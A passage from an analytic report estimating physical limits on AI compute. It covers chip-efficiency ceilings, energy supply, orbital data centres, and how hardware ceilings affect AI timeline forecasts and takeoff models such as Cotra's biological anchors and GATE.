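Published estimates disagree most about devices that nobody manufactures. A transistor that switches reliably on about one electronvolt would make 200-fold headroom plausible for arithmetic. If a switch needs 100 electrons at one electronvolt each, as Frank expected for ordinary transistors, the same model gives only 11- to 14-fold headroom over Rubin at 4 bits, even with ideal wires. Reversible and analog circuits could exceed either figure, but the best measured saving from reversible logic in ordinary CMOS so far is a factor of 1.4, for an adder.

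## Upper bounds on total AI compute from energy supply

A limit on operations per joule, combined with a limit on energy, gives a limit on total computation:

total compute = power × FLOP/J × time

NVIDIA's plans for Rubin imply about 1.4e13 4-bit operations (FP4) per joule for a whole site. At that efficiency, a 1-gigawatt data centre could perform 4.4e29 4-bit operations a year. The largest AI data centres are now approaching a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI.

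In *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), the International Energy Agency forecasts that the world will consume 30,700 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2027. That averages about 3,500 gigawatts over the year's 8,760 hours, and a tenth of that average is about 350 gigawatts.

AI's present share is less certain. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of all data centres at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects that AI-focused ones will triple theirs by 2030. Tech Jack Solutions, a weak secondary source, quotes an IEA projection of 465 TWh for 2030 that seems to cover only AI-focused centres. If so, these centres used about a third of that in 2025, which is 155 TWh, an average of 18 gigawatts, or about 0.5% of world electricity.

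| Case | Power (GW) | FP4/J | FP4 per second | FP4 per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large site, Rubin | 1 | 1.4e13 | 1.4e22 | 4.4e29 |
| AI-focused data centres of 2025, refitted with Rubin | 18 | 1.4e13 | 2.5e23 | 8e30 |
| 10% of world electricity, Rubin | 350 | 1.4e13 | 4.9e24 | 1.5e32 |
| One large site at the CMOS ceiling | 1 | 4.7e15 | 4.7e24 | 1.5e32 |
| 10% of world electricity at the CMOS ceiling | 350 | 4.7e15 | 1.6e27 | 5e34 |

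Every row assumes that the chips run at their peak rate all year, and the last two also assume that all the power goes into arithmetic. If memory did not improve, training at the ceiling would be about 22 times less efficient, and the figure in the last row would fall to roughly 7.5e25 operations per second.

One gigawatt at the CMOS ceiling provides about as much compute as a tenth of the world's electricity with Rubin. In this table, power and efficiency can therefore each grow by a factor of about 340.

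An older forum post, *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, considered only efficiency. It argued that progress would slow once chips neared the Landauer limit, because further gains would have to come from new algorithms. A commenter replied that people could supply more power. The commenter estimated that US computers used about 1e10 watts while about 1e15 watts of sunlight fell on the country, leaving room for power use to grow by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

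### How much energy Earth could supply

Forethought made a similar estimate in its 2025 note on physical limits, setting aside regulation and other human constraints. It estimated that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of global electricity. It assumed that this share could rise 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%, and that solar power on Earth could capture 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. Together, these increases would power 300,000 times as many chips, or about 5 orders of magnitude more. Collecting all the Sun's output would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

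The factor of 3,000 looks far too high. People use energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, so 3,000 times as much is 60,000 terawatts. That is half of the roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight that Earth absorbs, including its oceans and atmosphere. The ground receives an average of about 185 watts of sunlight per square metre, so a panel with an efficiency of 22% yields about 41 watts per square metre. Generating 60,000 terawatts of electricity would take panels covering nearly three times Earth's surface.

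In Forethought's calculation, solar panels would cover less area if electricity alone grew 3,000-fold, from 3.3 to about 10,000 terawatts. They would still cover 240 million square kilometres, 1.6 times the planet's land area.

If panels covered a more modest 1% of the land, an area about the size of Mongolia, they would produce around 60 terawatts, 17 times present electricity use. With 10% to 30% of that, AI would have 340 to 1,000 times the power it used in 2025, an increase of 2.5 to 3 orders of magnitude, compared with Forethought's 5. Panel manufacturing would also have to expand enormously. The IEA expects solar output to rise by 600 TWh in 2026, equalling the record, and at that pace reaching 60 terawatts would take almost 900 years.

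Waste heat limits solar power less than it limits other energy sources. The ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight that panels collect, although panels are darker than desert sand and absorb somewhat more. Nuclear power adds new heat. Releasing 60,000 terawatts of heat would add about 118 watts per square metre at the Earth's surface, while human activity so far has added a net 3 watts or so per square metre, mainly through greenhouse gases. Keeping the extra heat below 1 watt per square metre would cap sources that add new heat at around 510 terawatts, 25 times present energy use.

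The arithmetic behind the last 9 orders of magnitude is sound. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Google researchers Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) gives the Sun's output as 3.86e26 watts, about 6 billion times 60,000 terawatts. But collecting it would mean surrounding the Sun with panels, and Forethought offers no design or date for that.

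### Projections of computing's energy use

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), a research consortium funded by chipmakers, projected in their *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020) that the energy used by general-purpose computing would double about every three years, while world energy production would grow by about 2% a year. Slides for their *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021) conclude that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produces.

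The published numbers don't quite give that date. In the slides, computing used about 1e18 joules in 2018, when the world produced some 600 times as much energy. At the stated growth rates, computing's energy use would match world energy production around 2048. It would match world electricity production, which was about 100 times computing's use in 2018, around 2040.

EEPower's *Running Out of Power for Data Centers* describes an earlier industry roadmap that also put the crossing at 2040. That roadmap assumed 1e-14 joules per bit transition, while the 2021 slides assume 1e-16. Using a hundredth of the energy per bit would by itself delay the crossing by about 20 years, so the 2021 slides must assume far more computation, unless the two figures cover different parts of the system.

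SIA and SRC expected market forces to flatten computing's growth before it consumed all the world's energy, and used the projection to argue for research funding. They proposed getting more computation from each bit transition. In processors built since 1971, instructions per second have grown with roughly the two-thirds power of bit transitions per second, so a hundredfold increase in instructions takes a thousandfold increase in transitions. They calculated that raising the exponent by about 30% would cut energy use by a factor of a million.

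Current forecasts for data centres are much lower than an extrapolation of this kind. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. That would be just under 3% of the 33,600 TWh the agency forecasts for all electricity demand in 2030, as reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The data centre forecast is almost the same as the 945 TWh in the 2025 base case of the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, because the agency expects supply bottlenecks to offset the boom in investment.

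The IEA's projection may be too low for AI. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, while the projected tripling over five years would require growth of only 25% a year, adding about 7 gigawatts of average demand annually. NVIDIA's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion. Annualised, that corresponds to 12 to 19 gigawatts of new capacity a year from one supplier, at the $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt it quotes for Blackwell and Rubin. Some of that revenue comes from other products, some new chips replace old ones, and data centres draw less than their full capacity on average. Still, either consumption will grow faster than the IEA expects or power shortages will delay the use of many chips.

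The United States has the widest range of published forecasts. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) cites a projection that US data centres' annual electricity use will rise from 176 TWh in 2023 to between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. Suppliers would have to add 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts of average power each year where the data centres are.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies hope to avoid these limits by putting AI chips on solar-powered satellites. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, a solar panel is in sunlight almost all the time. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a panel in such an orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. The orbiting panel also needs no land or grid connection.

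The main physical constraint on computing in space is mass. Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that each megawatt of computing equipment needs 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators. With batteries and the rest of the spacecraft, the total mass is 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, so a one-gigawatt system would weigh 34,000 to 59,000 tonnes. SpaceX's Starship, the only rocket near the required scale, is meant to carry about 150 tonnes when fully reusable, so the system would take 230 to 390 launches.

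The radiators are necessary because a vacuum carries no heat away by air or water. A surface at absolute temperature T loses heat only as infrared radiation, and the net heat it can shed per square metre is

q = 2 × ε × σ × T⁴ − absorbed heat

for a flat panel that radiates from both sides. Here ε is the emissivity, about 0.9 for a good coating, and σ is 5.67e-8 W/m²K⁴. A reader's comment on *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* works through a radiator at 20°C. It emits 770 watts per square metre and absorbs 248 from the Sun and Earth, which leaves 522. A megawatt then needs about 1,900 square metres.

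Hotter radiators can be much smaller. Varma, in *Musk's Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore's Law Stays Slow*, assumes radiators at 75°C weighing 5 kilograms per square metre, and gets 660 square metres, or 3.3 tonnes, per megawatt. The chips would then run at around 100°C. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) notes that higher temperatures increase leakage and shorten the chips' lives, so lower efficiency offsets some of the saving in mass. Cooling nonetheless seems manageable. Forethought puts it at 2% to 5% of total cost, though nobody has flown radiators that light at the necessary scale.

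Launch prices matter more. The table gives Forethought's cost estimates for a gigawatt over five years, each including $25.6 billion of computing hardware.

| Location | Launch price per kg | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, grid power | – | 37.6 |
| Earth, solar panels with gas backup | – | 36.8 |
| Orbit | $250 | 48.2 |
| Orbit | $100 | 35.0 |
| Orbit | $50 | 30.3 |

The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter equipment. Launches now cost about $1,500 per kilogram, and Forethought expects $100 once each Starship flies about ten times. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think $200 is plausible by around 2035 if SpaceX averages 180 Starship launches a year. Orbital operators can't replace broken chips, so Forethought assumes they lose 9% of their computing capacity each year.

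Even with cheap launches, the saving is modest, because chips cost the same in orbit as on the ground. At the $40 billion per gigawatt that NVIDIA expects for Rubin, moving from the grid to orbit would save about 5% if launches cost $100 per kilogram. The stronger argument for orbit is speed, if it lets companies avoid waiting years for a grid connection.

SpaceX has the largest plans. In January 2026 it applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, which it called a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (FCC, 2026), meaning one that uses its star's full output. The FCC granted the licence on 25 November (Digital Journal, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). On 1 December, NVIDIA presented Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin platform redesigned for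 space with SpaceX (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026).

Published specifications for the first satellite, AI1, have changed over the year. In June, Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) gave its power as 150 kilowatts. By October, the Russian-language *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026) reported solar panels of more than 250 kilowatts. *Starmind AI1* (Schock, 2026) lists a radiator of 110 square metres for the 150-kilowatt design. Even if that radiator emitted heat from both sides and absorbed none from outside, it would have to run at about 67°C, so a 250-kilowatt version of the satellite would need a larger or much hotter radiator.

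A million such satellites would supply 150 to 250 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the world's electricity. SpaceX's stated goal is to add 100 gigawatts a year, which would use up the licence in about two years. According to *Starmind* (Canales, 2026), the company expects this to take "thousands of launches per year". With Turyshev's figures for mass, it would take 23,000 to 39,000 launches a year. To stay below 10,000, SpaceX would have to carry 200 tonnes per flight and cut the mass to about 20 kilograms per kilowatt.

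Regulators have so far approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, enough for roughly half a gigawatt. The licence requires only one satellite by November 2033. Canales, who once worked for a company that opposed the licence, expects a pilot fleet at most.

Starship's recent flights have gone better. *Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Starship deployed satellites in orbit for the first time in September and that SpaceX caught the upper stage after an orbital flight in November. Schock gives 2027 as the earliest date for AI1 prototypes. Other projects are smaller. Starcloud, a start-up, raised $250 million in August (Deutscher, 2026, *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*), and a Chinese constellation of 12 satellites has run a language model. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that heat and available energy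 limited how much computing a Chinese test satellite could do. It regards large orbital data centres as plans rather than a proven technology.

If the plans succeed, computing in orbit would substantially raise the energy bound but not remove it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the band of orbits along the day-night line has room for terawatts of computing, comparable to the world's current electricity use.

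### Which limit binds first

Over the next five years, chip supply will probably be the tightest limit worldwide, followed closely by grid connections. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks alongside gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. Epoch AI estimates that developers can build a gigawatt site in about two years. Developers can avoid some grid delays by generating their own power, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation at data centres by 2030. Once memory supply recovers, grid connections could become the main constraint, particularly in the United States. Energy itself will not be scarce, because data centres account for less than a tenth of the expected growth in world electricity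 use.

Over fifteen years, the speed of building power plants and grids is likely to be the main limit on total AI compute. If AI-focused data centres kept increasing their consumption by 50% a year, they would need 350 gigawatts by about 2033 and more than twice the world's present electricity by 2040. The world is adding about 1,100 TWh of electricity a year, an average of 126 gigawatts. If AI took a quarter of each year's addition for fifteen years, its consumption would reach roughly 490 gigawatts, 27 times its 2025 level. The chips to use that quarter would cost about $1.3 trillion a year at Rubin's price per gigawatt, less than three times NVIDIA's current annual rate of revenue, so manufacturers could plausibly supply them. Forethought thinks orbital data centres could make up much of the new capacity in the 2030s, but that depends on Starship becoming cheap and flying thousands of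 times a year.

Over fifty years, energy becomes the limit on AI compute unless growth slows. If world electricity use grew by 2% to 3.6% a year, it would rise 3- to 6-fold, and a 10% to 30% share would give AI 50 to 320 times its 2025 power. If AI's power use grew by 50% a year, it would exceed the power of all the sunlight Earth absorbs by the mid-2060s.

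## What the estimates imply for compute growth and timelines

A ceiling becomes a date once it is combined with a rate of progress. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, headroom of H lasts

years = ln H / ln g

At 40% growth a year, chips would take about 16 years (ln 207 / ln 1.4) to achieve the 207-fold gain over the H100 that Ho and colleagues estimated as the limit. Counting from 2023, they would reach it around 2039. The estimated range of 50- to 1,000-fold gives 12 to 21 years, or between 2035 and 2044.

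### Dates of exhaustion

The table repeats the calculation for four of the ceilings over Rubin, starting from the end of 2026. The annual rates of improvement are about 12%, which new manufacturing processes alone provide; 40%, the measured trend for AI chips; and 100%, a hypothetical case of much faster progress.

| Ceiling | Headroom over Rubin | 12% a year | 40% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
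| Roadmap wires and voltage, 8-bit | 7 | 2044 | 2032 | 2029 |
| Training with stacked DRAM, 4-bit | 40 | 2059 | 2037 | 2032 |
| CMOS arithmetic, 16-bit | 150 | 2071 | 2041 | 2034 |
| Thermodynamic limit, 8-bit | 4 million | 2161 | 2072 | 2048 |

The time needed to reach the ceiling depends more on the growth rate than on errors in the estimated ceiling. A ceiling ten times higher adds only 6.8 years at 40% annual growth, but 20 years at 12%.

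Slower progress delays the date when the headroom runs out, so a late date is not necessarily good for chip buyers. Progress will also probably slow well before it stops. Suppose efficiency initially grows 40% a year with 150-fold headroom, and the growth rate falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude that remain. After ten years, growth would be down to 19% a year and chips would be 12 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 29 times if growth had stayed at 40%.

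### What has driven the growth of training compute

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In an overview of AI energy use, it also reports that the power needed for such training has doubled annually, while hardware efficiency has improved by 40% a year. Together these account for 2.8-fold annual growth in compute, so the remaining factor of 1.8 must have come from something else.

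| Source of growth | Factor per year | OOMs per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More power | 2.0 | 0.30 | 43% |
| Better energy efficiency | 1.4 | 0.15 | 21% |
| Remainder, mostly longer training runs | 1.8 | 0.25 | 36% |
| Total | 5.0 | 0.70 | 100% |

The remainder is consistent with another Epoch AI finding, that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If efficiency stopped improving but the other trends continued, training compute would still grow 3.6-fold a year. If training runs also stopped getting longer, it would grow twofold a year, the same rate as power.

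Training runs cannot keep getting 1.8 times longer each year, because a three-month run would grow to about two and a half years after four years. Long runs also tie developers to old chips and methods. Suppose a run has to finish by a fixed date, and the effective compute available per day grows at a continuous rate r for each year the developer delays the start. A run of length T then yields total effective compute proportional to T × e^(−rT), which is largest when T is 1/r. With power, efficiency and algorithms improving by factors of 2, 1.4 and 3 a year, the best length is about 5.6 months. If efficiency stopped improving, the best length would rise to 6.7 months, so longer runs would make up for only a little of the lost progress.

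Epoch AI expects that if training runs stop getting longer, training compute could grow more slowly after 2027, unless developers respond by using more chips.

Costs give a similar breakdown. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, so the remaining 1.4-fold annual growth in training compute comes from cheaper computation. That is close to the measured 1.49-fold annual gain in chip performance per dollar. By either measure, hardware progress accounts for about a fifth of the growth in training compute.

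Better performance per dollar accounts for a larger share of compute growth across the AI industry as a whole than in the largest training runs, mainly because developers have been raising their spending on those runs so quickly. The total computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and better performance per dollar accounts for 44% of that growth in logarithmic terms. Without it, growth would fall to about 1.7-fold a year.

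### Why spending and power are nearer constraints

Spending on AI compute cannot keep growing at its current rate for much longer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure will be almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, and finds that the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. After three more years at that growth rate, Anthropic would be spending about $2.6 trillion a year, roughly 8% of the present US economy. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year.

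Power will run short almost as soon. The record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI. If that trend continued from one gigawatt, it would reach 350 gigawatts, a tenth of the world's electricity, in about seven years. In that time, chip efficiency growing at 40% a year would improve only 11-fold, far less than the CMOS headroom of about 150-fold.

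Forecasts for 2030 are more modest. According to Modern Power Systems, a study by Epoch AI and EPRI, a US electricity research institute, projects that a leading training run could need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. The study also projects that total US AI capacity will grow from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50. At the $40 billion per gigawatt that NVIDIA quotes for Vera Rubin, the hardware for a 4-gigawatt site would cost $160 billion.

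At present rates, shortages of power and money would slow compute growth years before chips reached the CMOS ceiling. Efficiency still affects both constraints, because each improvement lets a developer do more computation with the same power connection, so a hardware ceiling would make both shortages worse.

### Cotra's 2020 forecast

The best-known timeline forecast with an explicit hardware ceiling is Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called the biological anchors report. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She first used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute the training would need with 2020 algorithms. The lowest estimate was about 1e24 FLOP, which is what a human brain performs in 32 years, and the highest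 was about 1e41 FLOP, which is what all animal brains performed over evolution.

Cotra multiplied spending by FLOP per dollar to estimate how much compute a developer could afford, and assumed that better algorithms would gradually reduce the amount required. She assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year, and level off by 2100 after about a 2-million-fold gain (6.3 OOMs). This gave a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

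*Transformative AI and Compute* summarises how she thought hardware could improve 144-fold in the first 20 years or so.

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning, including lower precision and cheaper communication | 6 |
| Research costs spread over longer product lives | 2 |
| Sale prices spread over longer service lives | 2 |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and further optimisation | 2 |

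The product of these factors is less than the 256-fold gain her trend gives over 20 years. Two of the five factors, which together multiply to four, are savings that come from slower progress, which lets manufacturers spread their research costs over more chips and owners keep each chip for longer.

The case for six OOMs was much less detailed. Price-performance had improved more slowly in recent years, but the earlier, faster trend had lasted for decades, through several changes of technology. Cotra thought it would be wrong to extend the slow trend for several times as long as the fast one had lasted. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists optical computing, three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing as the technologies Cotra thought might help in the long run. Cotra called her hardware forecasts the estimates "most likely to be knowably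 mistaken" and said she had not consulted hardware experts. She considered them most solid up to about 2040.

Her ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar looks out of reach for conventional chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6e7 joules, so even if the hardware were free, it would have to perform 2.8e16 operations per joule. That is six times the CMOS ceiling at 4 bits and nearly 100 times the ceiling at 16 bits. Reaching 1e24 FLOP per dollar would take much cheaper electricity or one of the new technologies she mentioned.

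This has less effect on her median than one might expect. At a doubling every 2.5 years, FLOP per dollar rises about 7,100-fold by 2052 and does not reach 2 million until about 2072. A sharp cap at 10,000 would therefore have left the median almost unchanged. A cap at 2,300, the price headroom derived earlier from free hardware and the CMOS ceiling, would have delayed it by about four years, and a cap at 207 by about twelve. (These delays assume that after 2052 algorithms improve by 30% a year and spending grows by 3%.)

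### How the forecast has held up

FLOP per dollar has grown faster than Cotra predicted, at least in Epoch AI's units. It has risen 49% a year since 2023, and even the low end of the confidence interval, 36%, is above the 32% she predicted. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but performs roughly 200 times as many bit-operations per second. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar in about nine years, which is also about 49% a year.

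Some of this gain comes from narrower number formats. At a constant 16 bits, the GB300 performs about 1.8 times as many operations per dollar as an H100 at its 2023 price. That is an improvement of about 24% a year, below Cotra's rate. She expected lower precision to help, but counted only a factor of two for moving from 16 to 8 bits.

Cotra's 2020 starting point was too pessimistic, and in 2022 she raised her estimate for 2025 roughly tenfold, to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar. According to Hadshar, she had based the original figure on an older GPU, on rental prices two to three times what large companies pay, and on a utilisation of one third instead of about a half. The revised estimate was close to the 4.1e18 or so 16-bit FLOP per dollar that a GB300 delivers at 50% utilisation, counting its $42,000 price and five years of electricity. Including servers and networking would lower the GB300's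 figure.

Cotra's forecast and Tom Davidson's 2023 update to it were much further off on algorithms than on hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) discusses a review by John Crox, which found that both forecasts were close on spending and price-performance. But they expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30% a year, and it grew about 200%. They also left out the growing length of training runs. As a result, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Crox puts the actual figure at 10.7-fold. With corrected inputs, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 instead of 2043.

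The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the conclusion of Cotra's report mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten replies that AI seems on track to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption turned out not to matter much. That reply depends on algorithmic efficiency and spending continuing to grow quickly. Under Cotra's assumption of slower algorithmic progress, hardware supplied a much larger share of the growth, and Nostalgebraist's objection would have had more force.

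### Slower hardware with slower spending

Hadshar shows that Cotra's model gives a later date when several inputs are less favourable. In 2022, a forecasting tournament asked people with strong forecasting records about compute prices, the cost of the largest training run and algorithmic efficiency. Using their median answers moves the model's date from 2050 to about 2090.

| Input | Cotra | Tournament median |
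|---|---|---|
| Halving time of compute price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute requirements | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Between 2025 and 2050, the slower fall in prices alone would make compute per dollar 15 times lower. Slower growth in spending has a larger effect, a factor of about 130, not counting the 29-fold difference in starting levels. Hadshar also identifies spending growth as the largest cause of the gap. The forecasters expected even later dates than the model gave with their inputs.

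Their hardware and spending forecasts were soon out of date. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was above their 90% range for 2024, and its estimate for the largest training run exceeded their median.

### Forecasts to 2030 and a later slowdown

Forecasts that end around 2030 require very little of the remaining headroom. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concludes that training compute, investment, hardware and energy will likely keep growing exponentially until then. Its forecast of training power combines trends in compute, efficiency and run length. At 40% a year, efficiency would rise 3.8-fold from 2026 to 2030, which is less than even the sevenfold headroom implied by roadmap values for wires and voltage. Memory could still limit some workloads, because current HBM leaves almost no headroom for generating text with long contexts.

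The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, assumes that chips improve about 1.35-fold a year and production grows 1.65-fold, for a combined increase of about 2.2-fold a year. Chips would improve about 2.5-fold over the three years to the end of 2027, so none of the ceilings for arithmetic would affect the scenario.

Hardware matters more in arguments for a slowdown after about 2028. If developers could no longer increase their spending, compute would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. If that improved 1.4-fold a year, a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would take about 20 years, compared with a little over four at the recent fivefold rate. A one-time cut in chip margins could shorten this by a few years. If investment grew 10% a year, compute growth would rise to 1.5-fold a year. Supply-side figures give a similar rate, with 30% annual growth in chip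 production and 20% annual improvement in chips yielding 1.6-fold growth.

In such a slowdown, hardware progress would supply most of the growth in compute, so a ceiling on hardware would limit that growth much more. The required 1,000-fold gain exceeds the 16-bit CMOS headroom of about 150-fold, so the rest would have to come from lower prices, narrower number formats or new kinds of hardware.

### How far a ceiling moves the timelines

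Algorithmic progress further reduces the importance of hardware. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They used open models to exclude the effect of falling profit margins and divided by the decline in hardware prices, which left an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates, of about threefold and fourfold a year.

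If algorithms improve threefold a year while training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and energy efficiency accounts for only about an eighth of that growth in logarithmic terms. If energy efficiency stopped improving, effective compute would still grow 11-fold a year.

Some estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the annual gain at 16- to 60-fold. It measures the fall in training compute needed to match an existing capability, and that compute may be easier to reduce than the compute needed to reach a new capability.

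The next table shows how much a ceiling would delay a milestone that requires 1,000 or 1 million times the effective compute of 2026. In both scenarios, efficiency grows 40% a year until it reaches the ceiling. In the fast scenario, everything else keeps growing at its recent rate. In the slow scenario, growth in compute from other sources drops to 10% a year and algorithms improve 30% a year, the rate Cotra expected.

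| Scenario and required gain | No ceiling | 150-fold ceiling | 7-fold ceiling | No further efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 1,000-fold | 2.6 years | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Fast, 1 million-fold | 5.1 years | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Slow, 1,000-fold | 10 years | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| Slow, 1 million-fold | 20 years | 25 | 33 | 39 |

If recent growth continues, even an immediate end to efficiency gains would delay the larger milestone by less than a year. In the slow scenario, a 150-fold ceiling would delay it by five years and a 7-fold ceiling by 13. The dispute over CMOS limits therefore matters mainly to people who expect transformative AI after 2040 rather than around 2030.

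The test probably understates the effect of a ceiling, because it treats algorithmic progress as independent of hardware. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so slower hardware progress could slow algorithmic progress too. Scarce compute would give them more reason to find efficient methods, but it is unclear whether this would make up for running fewer experiments.

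## Hardware limits in models of AI takeoff

The timeline forecasts in the previous section mostly extend past growth rates. Takeoff models estimate how those rates would change once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest part of human work to doing nearly all of it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures its length as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means organisations could profitably put the AI to work within a year.

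This definition covers only what AI can do. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* treats AI's effect on the world separately, because regulation or safety concerns could delay the use of capable systems for years.

### Three feedback loops

If AI systems help build better AI, the improved systems can help even more. Forethought divides this feedback into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, training data and the way a finished model uses its computing time. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

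Forethought estimates how much each loop can still increase effective compute, in orders of magnitude (OOMs). The gains from the loops multiply, so their OOMs add. The last column of the table replaces Forethought's hardware figures with two lower estimates from earlier sections: about 2 OOMs of headroom for CMOS chips, and up to 3 OOMs of extra power from solar panels on 1% of the Earth's land.

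| Loops that contribute | Forethought's total (OOMs) | With lower hardware figures |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | 14 |
| All three, with energy captured on Earth | 23 | 17 |
| All three, with the Sun's whole output | 32 | – |

Software accounts for about half of the 23 OOMs and 70% of the 17, and its estimate is the least certain. A human brain performs roughly 1e24 FLOP during a lifetime of learning, and Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 1e29. If the brain's operations and the computer's are counted as equally useful, the model would learn 5 OOMs less efficiently than a person. Forethought added another 4 to 10 OOMs for better data and for algorithms better than the brain's, which gave a range of 9 to 15, and used the midpoint of 12. If it had assumed 1e27 FLOP for GPT-6, the same steps would have given 10 OOMs.

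Epoch AI is much more cautious in the documentation for its economic model, GATE. It sets the default ceiling on software gains at 10,000-fold, or 4 orders of magnitude, within a range of 2 to 12 orders of magnitude.

### How a ceiling enters a model

A hardware ceiling limits the total improvement a feedback loop can produce, while returns to research and physical delays determine how quickly the loop reaches that ceiling. The 207-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for CMOS equals 7.7 doublings, and Forethought's estimate of 6.5 orders of magnitude for chip technology equals 21.6. The table shows how long each gain would take if the first doubling took two years.

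| Time per doubling | 207-fold (years) | 6.5 OOMs (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Always two years | 15.4 | 43.2 |
| Each 20% shorter than the last | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| Each 20% shorter, but at least six months | 8.2 | 15.2 |
| Each 20% shorter, but at least one year | 9.6 | 23.5 |

If the first doubling of efficiency takes two years and each later one takes 20% less time than the last, even an infinite number of doublings would take only ten years. A model with this kind of feedback needs a ceiling to avoid predicting infinite efficiency. The height of the ceiling has little effect on when it is reached, since one 15,000 times higher takes less than two extra years. But the 21st doubling would take about eight days, which is too short to manufacture a chip. If the model sets a minimum doubling time, the higher ceiling takes much longer to reach.

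A 20% reduction per doubling is faster than GATE's default values imply. *GATE* gives the growth rate of hardware efficiency H, measured in computation per dollar, as

growth rate = θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

Here φ measures how much harder research becomes as hardware improves, λ measures how much extra spending helps, and θ is a constant fitted to the present growth rate. The defaults are 0.14 for λ and 5.2 for λ/φ, so φ is about 0.027. If research spending doubled every time efficiency did, each doubling would take about 7.5% less time than the last. A 207-fold gain would then take 12 years, and a gain of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take 22 years.

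These times leave out the slowdown near the ceiling. GATE uses the same rule as the example in the previous section, in which growth falls in proportion to the OOMs that remain. It multiplies the growth rate by

(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_start)

With headroom of 207, the first tenfold improvement cuts growth by 43%. With 6.5 OOMs, it cuts growth by only 15%.

### The ceiling in GATE

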